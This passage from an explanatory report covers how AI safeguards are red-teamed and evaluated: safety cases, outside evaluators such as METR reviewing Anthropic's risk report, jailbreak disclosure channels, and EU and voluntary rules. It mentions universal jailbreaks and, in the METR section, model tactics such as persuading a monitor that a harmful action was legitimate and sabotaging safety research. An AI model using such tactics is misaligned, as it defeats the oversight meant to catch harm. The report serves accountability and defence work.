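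AISI lets the developer set the requirement, so a developer could follow every step and still choose a weak one. An absolute requirement isn't much use either, since AISI's experts had broken every system whose safeguards they had tested by December 2025. A better requirement would specify a type of attacker and an amount of effort. For instance, a skilled team without inside knowledge should need at least 100 hours to find a universal jailbreak. A red-team campaign could then show that the developer had failed to meet the requirement.

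### How a safety case combines the evidence

A safety case is a structured argument that a system is safe enough for a particular use. Its author divides the conclusion into smaller claims and gives evidence for each, so a critic can attack them one at a time. Engineers have long written safety cases for nuclear plants and railways. The AI Security Institute presented the example safety case by Clymer and colleagues as a way to make evaluations of safeguards actionable.

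The hypothetical developer in that example has red-teamers measure how much effort it takes to evade the safeguards. It then estimates how many would-be attackers that effort would stop and decides whether the remaining risk is low enough. After release, it keeps updating the estimate so it can respond when somebody finds an easier attack.

A simplified calculation with invented numbers shows how much a risk estimate depends on the red team's skill. Suppose 20 people a year would do serious harm with the help of an unguarded model. Red-teamers need 40 hours to find a jailbreak, and the developer estimates that only one in 20 of these people would keep trying that long without getting banned. The expected number who do serious harm then falls from 20 to 1. But if the red-teamers were mediocre and a capable attacker needs only four hours, perhaps half would last long enough, and the expected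 number is 10.

Evidence about the programme therefore belongs in the argument alongside the test result. The red-teamers' qualifications help show whether 40 hours is realistic. Repair records indicate how long a jailbreak would stay useful, and enforcement data indicate how many attackers the developer catches.

The share of people who would persist is probably the least certain number. Writing it down helps because others can dispute it, but doesn't make it more accurate. Readers may also trust a weak argument because it is well organised.

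Developers have begun to publish arguments of this kind. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) includes one about misalignment, or models pursuing unintended aims. The argument has eight numbered claims, including that the models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities and that Anthropic has considered the right threats.

### Independence and access

Someone who attacks a product through a public account doesn't work for the developer, but sees only the product's replies. Staff can see incidents, logs and unreleased versions, but they depend on the company for their pay. The Associated Press reported in *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* that OpenAI dismissed the three in October 2026 for what it called a "breach of trust" over sensitive information. The researchers disputed that account and accused the company of putting its own interests before safety.

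One compromise is to bring outsiders into the company. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that the company had started giving employee-like access to a team from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI models. A Japanese news report by 春夏冬 (2026), *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限 リスク分析の公表に拒否権持たず*, gives the details. Six METR employees received company hardware, office space and roughly the same access as Anthropic's own risk assessors. Anthropic withholds customer data, legally privileged material and, in most cases, the design of its models.

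METR can publish without Anthropic's approval. Anthropic can require redactions in categories agreed beforehand and has the final say on what falls into them, but METR may tell readers what access it had. Anthropic's other partners have weaker terms. At the lowest of its three levels of access, the company chooses what evaluators see, and they need its approval to publish. So "independently evaluated" can mean different things even at one company, and outsiders should ask which terms applied.

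METR's review of 20 October 2026, which predates the new terms, shows what non-public material can add. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, worked only from the internal version of the August report, and Anthropic had the right to veto or redact their review. They state that Anthropic made no redactions and that they changed none of their conclusions during its checks.

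The reviewers agreed that the risk of catastrophe from misaligned models was low in mid-July. According to 春夏冬, however, they thought this was mainly because the models weren't capable enough, not because of safeguards or training. They also weren't confident that Anthropic's methods would have detected a higher risk.

The internal version contained real examples of worrying model behaviour and of how Anthropic's monitoring had responded. After reading them, the reviewers judged the monitoring weaker than the public evidence had suggested, and saw a higher risk from two ways of sabotaging safety research. They could also identify which of the report's claims were doubtful. Anthropic's benchmark for covert capabilities missed tactics such as persuading a monitor that a harmful action was legitimate, and incidents had occurred of a kind that Anthropic had argued was unlikely.

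One of their two main recommendations was to red-team the monitoring system from end to end, even though they had already read a long internal description of it.

The review was about misalignment, not jailbreaks, so it is no evidence of how well Anthropic's products resist outside attackers. But outsiders should ask for records of real jailbreak attempts and what the monitoring did about them, which are a close equivalent of the review's most informative material. This is a single case, and another company's private evidence might be reassuring, so outsiders shouldn't assume that such records will always look worse than the public version.

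For misuse, the closest precedent is SecureBio's trial review of the chemical and biological section in Anthropic's previous risk report. SecureBio received the unredacted report and 110 more pages, and Anthropic answered more than 70 follow-up questions over two months. SecureBio agreed with the company's ratings, though Anthropic again had the right to veto or redact the review. On safeguards, the government institutes that tested Anthropic's classifiers in 2025 had deeper technical access than SecureBio did.

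Evaluators with deep access may not be able to show readers what they saw. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), to avoid helping competitors. METR was free to say so, and it listed which important evidence it could and couldn't discuss. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published the same day, METR agreed that the risk had been low but thought the models might already have crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold. Readers can't check much of the reasoning, so they have to decide how far to trust METR.

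Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, argues that outsiders shouldn't trust METR very far, because it has too few staff, is too close to Anthropic and has no authority that the company couldn't revoke. METR discloses that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works from a research centre that also hosts some of those employees. Gyges compares this with the rules for accountants, who would probably have to withdraw from an audit in similar circumstances.

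METR's published reviews are a partial answer. In May, METR (2026) wrote of Anthropic's February report, "We do not think the report adequately supports its conclusion." An evaluator willing to publish such criticism is more believable when it agrees with the company. But Gyges is right about authority. Anthropic compares its arrangement to the one in which regulators place examiners inside large banks, though a bank, unlike Anthropic, can't dismiss its examiners.

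Evaluators' funding is also a problem. Anthropic says evaluators shouldn't depend financially on the company they evaluate, and that in the long run a pooled fund or a government should pay them. Neither kind of funding exists yet, so Anthropic pays the consultancy Accenture directly for evaluation work. It is discussing arrangements in which METR and other nonprofits would fund part of their evaluation work themselves.

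### Barriers for testers without an invitation

Most researchers have to work from ordinary accounts. Barton-Cooper and Gleave (2026), in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It*, point out that trying to get harmful answers breaks developers' usage policies, which gives a developer grounds to close the account. The legal protections for security researchers may not clearly apply, because companies often exclude jailbreaks from their security programmes.

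Bans also complicate the measurements. If a developer closes an account halfway through a test, every later attack from it fails, even if the other safeguards are weak. Developers could register researchers and exempt their main accounts from bans, while letting them use a few ordinary accounts to measure how quickly enforcement works.

A researcher who finds a jailbreak may have nowhere to send it. According to Barton-Cooper and Gleave, only OpenAI and Anthropic offer a concrete route. For jailbreaks involving chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, both companies require researchers to be admitted to a bounty programme and sign a non-disclosure agreement. Anthropic's agreement covers even jailbreaks the company has already fixed. Google offers a thumbs-down button and a form for legal complaints, neither of which lets a researcher describe a method. In October 2025 Barton-Cooper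 emailed SpaceXAI about a universal jailbreak, with redacted evidence of instructions for a chemical weapon, and received only an automated reply.

These barriers make the absence of published jailbreaks for a product hard to interpret. The safeguards may be strong, or the people who broke them may have signed NDAs. Developers also grade the severity of reports themselves, often with unpublished criteria. An outsider can reasonably ask how many reports a company received, how it graded them and how long the fixes took.

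Anthropic has set up a more open channel for reporting cyber jailbreaks of Fable 5. Anyone can submit a jailbreak without signing an NDA, report it to other companies, and publish it after agreeing the timing with Anthropic. Anthropic doesn't pay for reports. Barton-Cooper and Gleave attribute this openness to outside pressure after the model's suspension, and they want equally open channels for jailbreaks on other subjects.

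### Disclosure without spreading the technique

Barton-Cooper and Gleave ask developers to do four things now: narrow their NDAs, publish their grading criteria, accept reports all year and share jailbreak data with each other. The narrower NDAs would still cover full prompts and harmful answers. Researchers could describe their work in general terms after a fix or an agreed period, and could always inform governments and other affected developers.

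They want an independent clearing house to be set up later. It would receive reports, grade them, warn every affected company at once and publish statistics for each model, including how long fixes take. Their precedent is CERT/CC, a centre that has coordinated the disclosure of software flaws since 1988. In July 2026 researchers from six American universities released FLARE-AI, a tool that sends reports of AI flaws into CERT/CC's process.

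One objection to disclosure is that it teaches attackers. Software makers can usually patch a particular hole, but a developer that blocks one jailbreak may leave many variations working, and a general description might be enough for a skilled person to build one. Google argues that such problems need "long-term, cross-disciplinary efforts". Barton-Cooper and Gleave reply that some methods let defenders block a whole class of jailbreaks from a few examples. Each claim can be true of some jailbreaks, which is a reason to decide case by case how long to withhold the details.

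For open-weight models, a fixed deadline would mean publishing a description of an attack that still works on downloaded copies. A clearing house would also hold a large collection of working jailbreaks, which would attract thieves. The two authors propose identity checks on submitters and secure storage for shared data, but don't discuss either risk in detail.

Secrecy also has drawbacks. Many jailbreakers already prefer posting on X to signing an NDA, and a jailbreak that works on several companies' models may stay unfixed at most of them if the person who found it can tell only one company. Gleave, who runs FAR.AI, has a professional interest in better access for outside testers, but the argument doesn't depend on that interest. Counts, severity grades and repair times are the most useful part of the proposal for buyers and also the least dangerous, because they would help buyers compare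 products without giving attackers any prompts.

### What the rules demand

| | Force | Activity | Document | Measured result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Article 55 of the EU AI Act | Law, for the most capable general-purpose models | Adversarial testing | Records of the tests, for regulators | No pass mark |
| White House Accord | Voluntary | Internal safety teams and outside auditors by 31 December 2026 | Minimum standards for internal controls, due by 31 January 2027 | None announced |
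| Paris Call | Voluntary | Outside testing "where appropriate" | Shared alerts about serious incidents | None |

Article 55 of the EU AI Act comes closest to requiring evidence. Developers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk" must conduct and document adversarial testing to find and reduce such risks. Under an annex to the Act, their technical documentation must describe the testing and include evaluation results. But the article doesn't specify how skilled the attackers should be, how long they should try or which safeguards should be on, and it sets no maximum success rate for attacks. Developers must give the documentation to the EU's AI Office on request, but they don't have to publish it.

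Article 92 of the Act does offer a way to obtain a measured result. It lets the European Commission evaluate a model itself, or appoint independent experts to do so, if the developer's documents aren't enough to judge compliance or if the Commission needs to investigate a systemic risk. The Commission's enforcement powers over these models began in August 2026. Buyers can't use those powers, but a developer has a stronger reason to report its tests accurately if it knows the Commission may repeat them.

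Companies signed the White House Accord in September 2026, and Anthropic describes the pledge as one to partner with independent external auditors or evaluators. Reuters reported in December, in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had accepted the two deadlines. A company could hire an auditor without letting the auditor attack anything. The standards due in January could change that if they require tests of safeguards, but standards for internal controls might just as well cover procedures and paperwork.

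The Paris Call of 9 November 2026 asks for less. The Next Web's *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth* reports that six countries and ten companies signed it, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, but not Google or Meta. The call sets no deadlines or common limits on risk. A signatory could decide that outside testing wasn't appropriate for a particular model and still claim to be keeping its promise.

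A regulator that wanted a measured result could adopt a minimum standard such as FAR.AI's. Developers would then have good reason to train against the listed techniques, and a pass would become less informative each year. The regulator could reduce this problem by letting independent testers choose the attacks, change them regularly and keep the prompts secret. It could also set no pass mark and require developers to publish the results, leaving buyers to decide how much resistance they need.
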